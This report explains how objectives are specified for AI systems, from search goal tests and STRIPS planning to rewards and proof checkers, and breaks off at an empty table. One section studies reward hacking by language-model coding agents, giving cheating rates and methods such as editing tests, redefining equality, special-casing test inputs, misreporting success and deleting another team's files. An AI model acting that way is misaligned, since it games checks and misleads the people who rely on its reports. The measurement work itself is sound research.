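# Specifying objectives for AI systems: goal tests, planning goals, queries and rewards

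## What an objective specification is and what it can express

An objective specification is a formal statement of what counts as success for an artificial agent. A designer writes it, and a program called the solver turns it into behaviour or an answer. Route planners, warehouse robots, theorem provers and game-playing systems all work from one, but its form differs between branches of artificial intelligence (AI). In search, it is a yes-or-no test on situations. In planning, it is a set of conditions. In knowledge representation, which deals with storing facts and reasoning from them, it is a question. In reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and error, it is a number for every step the agent takes.

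The specification can easily differ from the intention, which is what the designer actually wants. *1.6 Designing Agents*, a section of Poole and Mackworth's AI textbook (2023) on artint.info, gives the example of a delivery robot whose owner tells it to take all of the trash to the garbage can. The robot would satisfy the literal instruction by carrying everything in the building to the can. If it cannot reliably tell trash from other things, this may even be the only way to guarantee that it leaves no trash behind.

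Language models have made it easy to give a machine a task in plain language, but someone still has to write the formal specification, or at least be able to judge it. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of agents built on these models, found no system that turns ambiguous plain-language requirements into verified, complete safety specifications across open-ended tasks.

### Why designers state goals instead of behaviour

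Instead of specifying an objective, a programmer can write the behaviour directly, as early AI researchers did. Geffner (2018) recounts in *Model-free, Model-based, and General Intelligence* that these programs tended to fail on cases the programmer had not foreseen. After the 1980s, researchers increasingly worked on general algorithms for well-defined mathematical problems.

*The Principal–Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence* (Hadfield-Menell, 2021) explains the appeal of specifying an objective by comparing objectives with source code. A language for programming behaviour must be flexible enough to represent the behaviour the designer wants, and simple enough for a real person to pick out an acceptable behaviour from a huge number of bad ones. The result must also run on rich input, such as camera images, within limits of time and energy. Ordinary programming languages are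 flexible enough but far from simple enough. People find it too difficult to directly encode rules that steer a robot reliably through a cluttered room, and most programs do nothing coherent when they run on realistic sensor data.

An objective is much shorter than a solution, and the solver produces the solution from it, much as a C compiler produces machine code from C code. For example, a supervised learning algorithm takes a set of images labeled "cat" and "dog" and produces the weights of a neural network that classifies new images. One benefit is that a solver that works properly never returns pure nonsense, because whatever it returns achieves *some* objective.

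The specified objective may still be the wrong one, and here the comparison with compilers is less reassuring. A better compiler makes a program run faster without changing its meaning, but a better solver may find a way of satisfying the text of the objective that a weaker one would have missed. For this reason, Hadfield-Menell expects a faulty objective to do more harm as the system optimising it becomes more capable.

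Goals also combine better than behaviours do. Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, describe a rat that wants a big piece of cheese. In one situation it also wants a small blue piece off to one side, and in another a small pink piece off to the other side. Averaging the best paths for these two goals may send the rat straight to the big cheese, so that it misses both small pieces. The rat collects all three if the goals are combined before the best path is computed. A designer who had stored only the paths would have to start again for the combined task.

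### A parcel, two routes and some vocabulary

A robot in an office building is holding parcel A and must take it to the front desk. The short route takes 6 moves and ends at a wet patch, where the robot falls with probability 0.1 and loses the parcel. The dry route takes 10 moves and avoids this risk. Parcel B is in a side room, and fetching it adds 12 moves to the dry route, for a total of 22.

A *state* is a description of the world at one moment. According to artint.info's *3.2 State Spaces*, from the same textbook, it must contain everything needed to predict the effects of an action and to determine whether the goal holds. For the parcel robot, the state includes the positions of the robot, A and B, and whether the robot has fallen. It leaves out the battery level and whether the parcels are fragile, on the assumption that neither matters. This choice limits the objective, because a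 specification cannot mention a fact that the state omits. If the designer cares about broken china, they have to add fragility to the state before writing the objective.

An *action* is something the agent can do in a state, such as moving one cell or picking up a parcel. A *trajectory* is the resulting sequence of states and actions. A *policy* is a rule that gives an action for every state, including states the robot would reach only by accident. A plan for the dry route is a list of ten moves, while a policy for the same errand also covers what to do if somebody pushes the robot into the side room.

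Because of the wet patch, one policy can lead to different trajectories, so the designer needs a way to score the mixture. The usual score is the *expected value*, which is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. Suppose that delivering A is worth 20 points and every move subtracts 1. The short route then has an expected value of 0.9 × 20 − 6 = 12, and the dry route has 20 − 10 = 10, so the robot should risk the wet patch. If the parcel is worth 100 points, the expected values are 84 and 90, and the robot should stay dry. The two routes tie when the parcel is worth 40 points.

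artint.info's *12.2 One-Off Decisions* works through a close relative of this problem, in which a delivery robot may fall down the stairs. The accident has a probability of 0.2 on the short way and 0.01 on the long way, and the robot can put on heavy pads that soften a fall. With outcomes rated from 0 to 100, the short way without pads comes to 80.6 and the long way without pads to 79.2. The best choice is the short way with pads, at 83. A one-in-five chance of an accident turns out to be acceptable, entirely because of how somebody rated the outcomes.

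Those ratings differ in kind from the probabilities. Hadfield-Menell distinguishes the environment, which an agent can in principle learn from enough data, from the goal, which it cannot learn that way without further assumptions about how goals relate to behaviour. The parcel robot could estimate the 0.1 well by crossing the wet patch a thousand times, but it would not learn what parcel A is worth however many times it crossed.

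### Four ways to write the objective

In *The Problem of AI Alignment*, Shah sums up AI research as working out how to meet a specification, and lists what each field takes as given: goal states in search, formulas in logic, and reward functions in sequential decision problems. Most specifications are goal tests, planning goals, queries or rewards.

| Form | What the designer writes | What the solver may inspect | What comes back |
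|---|---|---|---|
| Goal test (search) | A function that answers yes or no for any state | The answer for each state it tries | A sequence of actions that ends in a "yes" state |
| Planning goal (planning) | A set of conditions, such as "A is at the desk" | Each condition separately, and how each action affects it | A plan |
| Query (knowledge representation) | A question, put to a body of stored facts and rules | The structure of the question and the stored knowledge | True, false or unknown, or a probability |
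| Reward function (reinforcement learning) | A number for each step | The numbers it receives; with a full model, the function itself | A policy |

How a solver can use an objective depends on what it may inspect. Suppose the designer wants both parcels at the desk, and the robot has so far delivered only A. A goal test returns "no", as it did before the robot set off. A planner can detect that one of the two conditions already holds and work on the other. A learner receives a signal of progress only if the designer assigned a reward for delivering A.

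Unlike the other kinds of objective, a query requires only an answer. A system succeeds at the query "Is parcel A at the desk?" by giving the answer that its stored knowledge supports, without moving anything in the building. For a robot to act on that answer, it needs a further rule that connects answers with actions.

In this report, "solver" also covers learners. Geffner uses the word only for programs that compute an answer from a model of the problem, and contrasts them with learners, which derive a function from data or experience. For someone writing an objective, the two are similar because both take in a formal statement of success and produce something the designer did not write by hand.

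### The form of a goal and its meaning

A reward of 7 means nothing on its own. Abel and Ho explain why using the distinction between syntax and semantics from linguistics. The *syntax* of a goal is the notation and the rules for combining its parts, such as numbers that add up over time or conditions joined by "and". The *semantics* is what the notation refers to, and for rewards they take this to be a preference among policies. Two reward functions that look different mean the same thing if they put all policies in the same order.

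In the parcel robot example, with A worth 20 points, the short route beats the dry one by 12 points to 10. Doubling every number makes the score 24 to 20, and adding 5 points to every trajectory's total makes it 17 to 15, so both edits preserve the preference for the short route. Adding 5 points to every move instead reverses the preference, giving the short route 42 and the dry route 60, because longer trajectories collect the bonus more often. Without a time limit, a robot that circles the corridor indefinitely would now outscore both.

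Goals with the same meaning can also differ in how useful they are. In Abel and Ho's example, a person wants to eat out less, which is roughly the same as wanting to cook at home more. The second wording is easier to plan from, because thinking of one dish to cook is simpler than thinking of all the restaurants to avoid.

A designer therefore needs to know what a notation is supposed to mean before choosing one. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, make this point with a designer, Alice, and a learning agent, Bob. Alice first has to decide what the task is, then find a signal that conveys it to Bob. Abel and colleagues treat reward as a means of conveying a task that Alice has already defined in some other way. People who work with rewards often treat the reward function as the definition of the task instead, which leaves them no way to ask whether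 it is the right reward function.

She can define it in three ways. She can name a set of acceptable policies and reject all the others. For the parcel robot, that set might be every policy that delivers A without crossing the wet patch. She can rank policies, with the dry route best, standing still worse, and dropping the parcel in the water worst. Or she can rank trajectories, which lets her judge what actually happened, for instance by preferring a dry delivery within 12 moves to any slower one.

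A ranking of behaviours carries information that a goal alone does not. Abel and colleagues use a small grid world with one goal cell and one cell on fire. "Reach the goal as quickly as possible" identifies the best behaviour, but by that standard an agent that never leaves the start and one that walks into the fire have failed equally.

### Expressivity

The *expressivity* of a form is the set of behaviours, or of rankings of behaviours, that it can pick out. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams et al., 2023) makes this definition precise. An environment E consists of states, actions, the probabilities of moving from one state to another and the probabilities of starting in each state. An objective specification is anything that ranks all policies in E, with ties allowed. Ord(X, E) is the set of rankings that form X can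 produce in E. X is at least as expressive as Y if, for every finite environment E, Ord(X, E) contains every ranking in Ord(Y, E).

They compare whole rankings, not only the policies at the top, because training often fails to find the best policy. The agent's behavior then depends on how the specification orders the policies below the best one.

A yes-or-no goal is coarse by this measure. Wellman and Doyle (1991), in *Preferential Semantics for Goals*, point out that it divides the possible states into those that satisfy it and those that do not, and gives no reason to choose between two plans that both succeed. The goal "A is at the desk" is satisfied whether A arrives in 10 moves by the dry route or in 22 with a detour through the side room.

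Sometimes the designer wants this coarseness. In *Goals vs. Rewards*, Rani, Booth and Sreedharan (2025) call an objective underspecified for a particular target trajectory if other trajectories would be equally optimal, and overspecified if a smaller objective would single out the target equally well. They warn that underspecification can produce unexpected behaviour. The warning is fair, but their definition is strict. If the building has two dry routes of 10 moves and the designer has one of them in mind, "A is at the desk by a dry route" counts as underspecified. Most designers would not care which route the robot took, and for them a set of acceptable policies is a more natural target.

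The most expressive form is a complete list of policies in order of preference, but such a list is too long to be useful. An agent in a building with only 20 states and 4 actions in each has 4²⁰ deterministic policies, about 1.1 trillion. Subramani and colleagues compared 17 forms and argue that none is both dominantly expressive and straightforward to optimise with current techniques. Markov rewards, which depend only on the latest step, are convenient to optimise but cannot express some tasks.

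### How good the answer has to be

A specification also has to settle what standard a solution must meet. artint.info distinguishes several.

An *optimal* solution is the best one by some measure. If the robot must deliver A with certainty and in as few moves as possible, the dry route at 10 moves is optimal. A *satisficing* solution is good enough. If the designer accepts any certain delivery within 25 moves, the 22-move detour also passes. An *approximately optimal* solution falls between the two because it must come within some margin of the best. A 10% margin would allow the robot 11 moves. This standard requires a measure of how much better one result is than another, because a ranking alone doesn't define what 10% worse means.

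A *probable* solution is likely to succeed but may not. The short route delivers the parcel with probability 0.9, so it qualifies if the designer requires 80% but not 95%. Geffner describes a stricter class of planning problems, in which actions incur costs and the agent must reach the goal with probability 1. The short route would not solve such a problem, however low its cost.

The choice of standard matters most when no plan is certain to succeed. Suppose a cleaner locks the door on the dry route. The solver can still return a plan to deliver through the wet patch if the designer asked for an 80% chance of success, but it returns nothing if the designer asked for certainty. In that case the goal provides, in Wellman and Doyle's words, "no guidance whatever" about what to do instead.

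## Writing a goal test for a search problem

In a search problem, the solver looks for a sequence of actions that leads from a start state to an acceptable state. Poole and Mackworth's textbook, Artificial Intelligence: foundations of computational agents, lists the parts of such a problem: a set of states, a start state, the actions available in each state, a function that gives the new state after each action, a goal test, and a criterion for the quality of a solution. The usual criterion is *path cost*, the sum of the costs of the actions in the sequence. Only the goal test and the path cost express what the designer wants, but a mistake in the other parts, which describe the world, can change the result just as much.

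### The parts, written out for the parcel robot

Suppose the office building has 100 cells. A state records the robot's cell and the location of each parcel, which is either a cell or the robot's grip. That makes 100 × 101 × 101 = 1,020,100 states. In the start state, the robot holds parcel A, and parcel B lies in the side room. The robot can move to a neighbouring cell, pick up a parcel or put one down. Each move has a cost of 1, and picking up or putting down a parcel has a cost of 0.

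The goal test is one line that returns "yes" if A is at the desk and "no" otherwise. It accepts 10,100 states, because the robot can be in any of 100 cells and B can be in any of 101 places. The solver may end in any of these states, including ones where B is in a puddle or the robot is parked in front of the fire door. A designer who wants to rule out such states has to add conditions to the test.

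The wet patch is harder to model because the function that gives the new state returns exactly one state for each action, so the designer has to decide what happens when the robot steps on the wet floor. The natural choice is the more likely outcome, in which the robot stays upright, but this leaves the 0.1 probability of a fall out of the problem. The solver then correctly returns the short route, which has a cost of 6 in the model, compared with 10 for the dry route. In the real building, one delivery in ten fails, and a better search algorithm would not prevent this.

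The designer can include the risk in the path cost. If parcel A is worth 100 points, a 0.1 chance of losing it costs 10 points on average, so the wet step should cost 1 + 10 = 11. The short route then costs 16, and the solver returns the dry one. If the parcel is worth only 20 points, the wet step costs 3, and the solver returns the short route, which costs 8 against 10 for the dry one. These choices match the expected values worked out earlier, but the method is exact only for a single hazard. With two wet patches, adding the penalties assumes a loss probability of 0.2, but it is actually 0.19 because the robot can lose the parcel only once.

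Another repair is to delete the action of stepping onto the wet patch. This is safer but more brittle, because the problem has no solution once the cleaner locks the door on the dry route. Changing the goal test alone would not rule out the wet route, because both routes end with A at the desk. The test could reject the wet route only if the state recorded that the robot had crossed water.

### Keeping the heuristic out of the objective

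The goal test determines which action sequences count as solutions, and the path cost ranks those solutions. Many search algorithms also use a *heuristic*, an estimate of the remaining cost from a given state to a goal. The heuristic guides the search and should not change what counts as a solution.

A*, the best-known algorithm of this kind, adds the cost so far to the heuristic's estimate and continues from the state with the lowest total. For the parcel robot, the estimate could be the number of grid steps to the desk, ignoring walls. Walls can only make a route longer, so this estimate never exceeds the true remaining cost. When an estimate meets that condition, A* finds a lowest-cost solution. Under the same condition, a more accurate estimate reduces the work of searching but doesn't change the solution's cost.

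Designers sometimes put a preference into the heuristic by mistake. Suppose every move still costs 1, and the designer adds 10 to the estimate for the cell just before the wet patch. Reaching that cell takes 5 moves, and the estimate there is 1 + 10, so the total is 16. The total along the dry route never exceeds 10, so A* completes the dry route first and returns it. But the preference is missing from the specification, which consists of the goal test and the path cost. If a colleague later replaces A* with uniform-cost search, which uses no heuristic, the robot will cross the wet floor again.

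### What an all-or-nothing test costs the solver

As the earlier two-parcel errand showed, a goal test does not measure partial progress, because in basic search the solver has no access to a state's internal structure.

A combination lock with four dials of ten digits shows how a goal test that only reports success or failure can lengthen a search. If the lock only opens or stays shut, a thief may have to try all 10,000 combinations. If each dial clicks at its correct digit, 40 tries are enough. The objective is the same in both cases, since the same combination opens the lock, but the second lock gives feedback on each digit.

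The parcel problem grows in the same way. With five parcels instead of two, it has about a trillion states. A heuristic can supply the missing feedback, such as by estimating the remaining cost as the distance from the desk to the farthest undelivered parcel, but someone has to devise an estimate for each new kind of problem. Planning programs can often compute one automatically because their goals consist of separate conditions.

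A big advantage of an opaque goal test is that the designer can use any test a computer can run, including a physics simulation or a compiler, without giving the solver a description of how it works.

### Constraint satisfaction and local search

The goal test is purely binary, but other parts of search use numbers. Path costs are numeric, and some search methods also score states.

In a *constraint satisfaction problem*, the designer lists variables, the values each may take, and constraints on how they combine. Say the robot has four parcels to deliver in four time slots, no two parcels may share a slot, and A must go before B. A solution gives every parcel a slot and violates no constraint, so the test is still yes or no. But the solver can check each constraint separately, so it can abandon a schedule as soon as two parcels clash, before placing the rest.

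*Local search* starts from a complete but faulty schedule and improves it by small changes. One common method repeatedly moves a parcel to whichever slot leaves the fewest violated constraints. The number of violations is a heuristic, so getting down to one is progress, but only a schedule with zero violations is a solution. The method can get stuck at one violation when no single change helps.

With a fifth parcel and only four slots, the yes-or-no problem has no solution. If the designer then accepts the schedule with the fewest violations, the solver can return one with a single clash. The violation count, which was only a hint for the search, is now the objective. This switch is easy to miss because the code may hardly change. It matters because a plain count treats all violations as equally bad, so a late box of printer toner counts as much as a late box of medicine unless the designer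 gives the constraints different weights.

Some local search problems have no goal test. If the robot must visit 50 rooms and return by the shortest tour, every order of rooms is a valid answer and the designer cares only about length. This is an optimisation problem. Calling the shortest tour a "goal state" doesn't help the solver, because it usually can't check whether a tour it has found is the shortest.

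### Tests and proof checkers for language models

Goal tests are now also used to train language models. A *unit test* is a short program that runs a piece of code on a chosen input and compares the output with the expected one. For a model that writes software, the state is the contents of the project folder, the actions are edits and commands, and the unit tests together form the goal test.

The Chinese company DeepSeek made this way of training famous in January 2025 with its reasoning model R1. For an early version, it rewarded mathematical answers that matched the known result and programs that passed their test cases. It didn't use a second neural network to judge correctness, partly because the model in training could learn to exploit such a judge. Researchers call the method reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The model earns a reward only when its output passes the check.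 IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* credits the method with many of AI's gains in reasoning.

By 2026 developers were widely using such checks to train models on software tasks and to judge finished models. NIST, the US standards agency, describes how training with these checks can converge on unintended solutions that still earn a high reward, a problem researchers call *reward hacking*.

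Unit tests cover only the inputs that somebody thought of. A *proof checker* can verify a proof that covers every possible input. Lean, the most prominent proof checker, is also a programming language. Its central program, the kernel, is small and checks proofs from any source, so nobody has to trust the model that wrote them (Freer and Subramanian, 2026, in *Lean*). Lean's chief architect, de Moura (2026, in *Lean*), describes a general-purpose AI that translated the compression library zlib into Lean, passed the library's test suite, and then proved the code correct for every possible input.

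The guarantee covers the proof, but not whether the formal statement expresses what its author meant. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) illustrates this with a faulty version of Fermat's Last Theorem: for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, with n at least 3, aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ. In Lean the natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false, but Lean still accepts it as well-formed. This error would come to light because no proof of the statement could pass. Contradictory conditions are a worse error. If the statement required n to be both at least 3 and below 3, for example, it would be trivially true and a one-line proof would pass.

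In practice, a formal statement sometimes differs from what was intended. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, and according to Xena, 290 of the theorems came with Lean code. In about 38 cases the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper settles Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a question in algebra open since 1960, but its Lean code proves only a corollary. OpenAI had published the code alongside the papers without claiming that it proved the full result. The Lean code for OpenAI's solution of the Navier-Stokes problem, a famous question about fluid flow, also differs from the accompanying paper. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Anders Hansen of Cambridge, whose team found the mismatch, thinks the code does contain a solution. OpenAI says the two may differ because its models found two distinct proofs.

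Reading the statement can take a lot of work. The company Axiom produced a checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. Its statement depends on definitions that take up about 5,600 lines of code. Xena knows of nobody who claims to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, the 26 exceptional cases. The best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom proved it, since a wrong definition would probably have made the theorem false.

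### Passing the test without doing the task

Unlike the parcel robot, a coding agent often has an action that rewrites its goal test, because the test files are in the same folder as the code. The agent can then reach a state where the failing test has been deleted, and that state passes the goal test.

In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) measured how often language models pass tests by cheating. They took 103 hard programming problems from one benchmark and 349 repair tasks in real software from another, SWE-bench, and altered the tests to contradict the written task. In the "one-off" version, they changed one expected value, so that a function whose correct output is 2 had to return 3. In the "conflicting" version, two tests required different results for the same input. They instructed the models to follow the written task, to stop if the tests were faulty and not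 to modify the tests, so any pass counted as cheating.

GPT-5, the highest-performing model tested, cheated on 76% of the one-off repair tasks and 54% of the conflicting ones, but on only 2.9% of the one-off programming problems. The cruder method was to edit the tests. Some models instead redefined equality so that a comparison always returned true, counted the calls to a function so that the same input could produce two different outputs, or wrote a special case for the exact input in the test.

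Small changes to the set-up greatly affected how often the models cheated. On the conflicting programming problems, GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 92% with a loose prompt to 1% with one that told it to stop and explain any flawed test. Hiding the tests brought cheating on the repair tasks close to zero, but the models then solved fewer of the original, fair tasks. Making the tests read-only preserved honest performance and stopped the models from editing the tests, but it didn't stop them from writing special cases or redefining equality.

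These figures describe 2025 models facing tests that nobody could pass honestly, so they don't show how often models cheat in everyday work. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) examined 8,600 real coding sessions and found that agents severely misrepresented their success in around 2% of them. One agent said it had converted a set of tests after deleting one it had failed to convert.

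Newer models differ widely in how often they cheat. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026, tests 20 models on ordinary tasks and reports the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios in 11 environments. Gray Swan ran each variant five times. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, gives the rest of the range as 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in shared file storage and deleted 9,100 MB that another team was still using.

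The uncertainty is large enough to leave the order of the top models unclear. The interval for Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. The gap between the top and bottom models is much larger than this uncertainty.

Even the low cheating rates add up. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* reports that Gray Swan wants a rate very close to zero because agents meet opportunities to cheat many times a day. If an agent meets 20 independent opportunities and cheats on each with probability 4.1%, the chance that it cheats at least once is 57%. If the probability is 0.8%, the chance is still 15%.

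A cheating rate also depends on the tasks and on what the evaluator counts as cheating. CheatBench, from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, puts Opus 5.5 at 11% and Grok at 78%, according to IT Brew. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* treats its figures as lower bounds, because the language model that reviews the transcripts may miss cases. In the experiments by Zhong and colleagues, such monitors caught 86–89% of cheating on the programming problems but only 42–65% on the repair tasks, where an agent could pass off a wrong change as "backward compatibility". *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) found that extra hidden tests barely improved detection, while a language model acting as judge did well in clear cases.

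### Signs of a bad test

A test is *too weak* if it accepts states that the designer would reject. "The robot is at the desk" is too weak for the parcel errand, because the robot would pass even if it had dropped the parcel on the way. The clearest sign of a weak test is that it passes in the start state or on an empty answer. Another is that a solution arrives much faster than expected. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, collected eight recurring flaws from past incidents into a checklist for benchmark designers, and built a tool that uses coding agents to look for such loopholes.

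Some weak tests check for the right final state but ignore how the agent reached it. NIST describes "solution contamination", in which an agent passes by finding information that it would not have in the real setting. The resulting code may be correct, so no test of the code alone will catch the problem. Hoang (2026), in *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, reports a similar case in chess. OpenAI's Astra secretly used a chess engine in all 20 runs when its prompt described the task as a test of its ability to play. When Hoang added a definition of "your own ability" that required the model to rely on its own thinking, it used the engine in none of 5 runs and lost all of them. Five runs is a small sample, but the large change suggests that part of the apparent cheating came from an undefined term.

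A test is *too strict* if it rejects states that the designer would accept. The parcel test would be too strict if it required A to lie in one particular cell of a desk that covers three. A known good solution that fails is a sign of this problem. Zhong and colleagues used a similar check in reverse. They tried the original correct fix and an empty one on each altered repair task and discarded the task if either passed, which removed 8.8% of the one-off versions. An ordinary test should accept the correct fix and reject the empty one.

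A test is *unreachable* if no sequence of actions leads to a "yes". "A is at the desk and in the robot's grip" is unreachable because the state gives each parcel only one location. A search algorithm can establish this by searching all 1,020,100 states and finding no solution. A language model agent usually can't search every state, so the evidence is indirect. Strong and weak models may all fail, or the only passes may come from bizarre solutions. Such tests are easy to write by accident. *Simulated Users & Sad AIs* makes this point about training tasks, using FrontierMath, an expert-reviewed mathematics benchmark, as its example of careful design. One wrong entry in an answer key is enough, because a model trained on that problem is then rewarded only for the wrong answer.

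The designer can let a language model report the equivalent of "no solution". When Zhong and colleagues let models end a task by flagging it for a human, the cheating rate on the conflicting repair tasks fell from 54% to 9% for GPT-5 and from 49% to 12% for OpenAI's o3. Claude Opus 4.1's rate changed much less. Allowing repeated attempts raised cheating on the conflicting tasks from 33% to 38%, averaged over all models, and honest passes on the original tasks from 80% to 83%.

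## Writing a goal that a planner can inspect part by part

A planning goal is a set of conditions that the solver, called a *planner* in this branch of AI, can check one by one. The designer also lists which conditions each action changes, so the planner can identify which actions would achieve the conditions not yet met.

### The parts of a STRIPS problem

The classic notation comes from STRIPS, the Stanford Research Institute Problem Solver, which planned for an early robot named Shakey. Keyder and Geffner (2014), in *Soft Goals Can Be Compiled Away*, give the modern definition. A STRIPS problem consists of a set of facts F, a start state I, a set of actions O and a goal G. A state is the set of facts that are true at one moment. Each action has *preconditions*, which must be true before the agent can take it, an *add list* of facts that it makes true, and a *delete list* of facts that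 it makes false. If the preconditions hold in state s, the next state is

s′ = (s ∪ Add) \ Del

To get the next state, the planner takes the old facts, puts in the ones the action adds and removes the ones it deletes. The goal G is a set of facts. A sequence of actions is a plan if each action's preconditions hold when it is applied and the final state contains every fact in G.

Suppose the parcel robot starts in the hall, so that I = {robot in hall, robot holds A, B in side room}, and the goal is {A at desk, B at desk}. Moving to the desk adds "robot at desk" and deletes "robot in hall". Putting A down there requires "robot at desk" and "robot holds A", adds "A at desk", and deletes "robot holds A". After these two actions, the state is {robot at desk, A at desk, B in side room}. This state contains only one of the two goal facts, so they are not yet a plan.

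Neither action mentions parcel B, so B stays in the side room. The designer names only what an action changes, and this convention was a large part of what Nilsson and Fikes (1970) contributed in *STRIPS*. In an earlier system by Green, the designer had to write a special rule saying that objects stay where they are when the robot moves, and the system might have to prove this again after every step.

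The convention also makes a forgotten deletion easy to miss. With 100 cells, the parcel problem has 302 facts: 100 for the robot's position and 101 for each parcel. The notation allows two of a parcel's 101 facts to be true together. If the designer forgets that putting A down deletes "robot holds A", the parcel ends up both on the desk and in the robot's grip, and a goal that requires both now has a plan. *The LAMA Planner* (Richter and Westphal, 2014) describes a planner, LAMA, that looks for groups of mutually exclusive facts and merges each group into one variable. If a planner like this fails to group A's locations, the designer should check the add and delete lists.

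### What the goal leaves open

A STRIPS goal usually describes many states at once. "A at desk" alone accepts the same 10,100 states as the earlier goal test. Adding "B at desk" leaves 100 states, one for each cell where the robot might stand, and adding the robot's cell leaves only one.

An omitted fact means something different in the start state than in the goal. If the designer leaves "robot at fire door" out of the start state, the planner treats it as false. If they leave it out of the goal, the plan can end with it either true or false, whichever is more convenient.

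### Working backwards from a difference

A planner can use the separate conditions for *means-ends analysis*. It finds a difference between the present state and the goal, finds an action that removes it, and treats that action's unmet preconditions as new goals. Newell, Shaw and Simon built this method into the General Problem Solver (GPS), which they first developed in 1957. *A Guide to the General Problem-Solver Program GPS-2-2* (Newell, 1963) describes the program's three types of goal: transforming one object into another, reducing a difference and applying an operator. Each could create further goals, which formed a tree. For every new kind of task, somebody had to supply a table of the operators that might reduce each difference. In a STRIPS problem, the add lists already contain this information.

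Suppose the robot has delivered A and is standing at the desk. The remaining difference is that B is not there. The action "Put B down at the desk" would add the missing fact, but its preconditions require the robot to be at the desk and holding B. The robot isn't holding B, and it can pick B up only in the side room. So the planner has found a chain of actions: go to the side room, pick up B, come back and put it down.

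The trip back is easy to overlook because a condition that holds now may not hold when the plan requires it. "Robot at desk" was true when the planner checked it, but fetching B makes it false.

### Estimating the remaining work

A planner also needs to judge which of several states is closest to the goal, and it can compute a heuristic for this from the STRIPS description.

The simplest heuristic counts the goal conditions that are still false. If five parcels must reach the desk, the count starts at 5 and falls by 1 with each delivery, so the planner can search for one delivery at a time. Suppose each delivery takes 12 actions and the robot has two options at every step. The whole task then has 2⁶⁰ possible action sequences, or about 10¹⁸, while five separate searches cover only 5 × 2¹² = 20,480. *Planning for Novelty* (2021) describes a planner that won the speed track of the 2018 International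 Planning Competition using this count as its only heuristic, combined with a preference for states unlike those it had already seen.

The count does not change between deliveries, whether the robot is one step from the desk or fifty. According to *Sketch Decompositions for Classical Planning via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a search that repeatedly lowers the count as soon as it can may also run into subproblems that are very hard or have no solution. For instance, if the door to the desk opens only one way, a robot that delivers A first lowers the count from 2 to 1 but can't go back for B.

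A more informative heuristic assumes that actions never make anything false. Hoffmann and Nebel (2011), in *The FF Planning System*, empty every delete list, find a plan for this easier problem, called a *relaxed plan*, and use its length as the estimate. The shortest relaxed plan would never overestimate the true distance, but finding it is NP-hard, so no known method does it efficiently in every case. Their planner, FF, instead finds a relaxed plan in polynomial time, without requiring it to be the shortest.

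They illustrate the method with three actions. The first makes a fact P true. The second needs P and achieves goal G₁, and the third needs P and achieves goal G₂. The earlier planner HSP estimated 2 actions for each goal separately and added the estimates to get 4. A relaxed plan uses P for both goals, so it has the correct length of 3.

The relaxation is misleading when the agent can use something up. If the robot has a key card that works once, a relaxed plan can open two doors with it, because in the relaxed problem the robot still has the card after using it.

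*Landmarks* are facts that must be true at some point in every plan. In *Ordered Landmarks in Planning*, Hoffmann, Porteous and Sebastia (2011) note that every goal fact is a landmark. They prove that deciding whether an arbitrary fact is a landmark is PSPACE-complete, as hard as planning itself. Planners therefore look for landmarks that are easy to find, working backwards from the goal. If all the actions that could first achieve a landmark share a precondition, that precondition is also a landmark.

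Richter and Westphal describe a box that must travel by truck and plane to another city. The only goal condition is that the box is at its destination, so the number of unmet goal conditions stays at 1 until the last step. But the box must also be at the airport at some point, and later in the plane. A planner that counts these two landmarks along with the goal has 3 items left at the start, 2 when the box reaches the airport, 1 when it is in the plane and 0 on delivery. The planner LAMA uses this count, together with a version of FF's heuristic, to estimate distance to the goal. It won its track at the 2008 planning competition.

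### The Sussman anomaly

These heuristics can give different results even on a tiny problem. Block C is on block A, and block B is on the table beside them. The goal is {A on B, B on C}. The planner may move one block at a time, if nothing is on top of it, and put it on the table or on another clear block.

The problem is named after Gerald Sussman, who used it in describing HACKER, a program that improved with practice. HACKER was the subject of his 1973 thesis, *A Computational Model of Skill Acquisition*. The problem exposed a flaw in planners that achieve one condition before starting on the next.

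Suppose the planner begins with "A on B". It moves C to the table and A onto B. To put B on C, it must then move A to the table, which undoes the condition it has just met. It then moves B onto C and A back onto B, for a total of five moves. Tate (1975), in *Interacting Goals and Their Use*, reports that STRIPS produced this plan.

Starting with "B on C" is worse because it takes seven moves. The planner puts B on C in one move, but this leaves A at the bottom of a stack of three. To free A, it must take B off C and then C off A. It then puts A on B, but B is no longer on C, so it has to take A off, move B onto C and put A back. HACKER could detect when an action undid an earlier goal, and it would then switch to the other order. That order caused the same problem, and the program ended up with the same plan as STRIPS.

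The shortest solution has three moves:

1. Move C from A to the table.
2. Move B onto C.
3. Move A onto B.

The first and third moves serve "A on B", and the second serves "B on C". Dyer's *CS 540 Lecture Notes* makes the general point that a planner has to interleave the steps for the two conditions to find this plan. Tate's program, INTERPLAN, did so by detecting that clearing A destroyed "B on C" and then moving the job of clearing A to the front. It solved the problem in about two seconds of computer time.

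The next table compares two of the heuristics with the true distance. The relaxed estimate is the length of the shortest relaxed plan.

| State | Goal conditions met | Relaxed estimate | Moves still needed |
|---|---|---|---|
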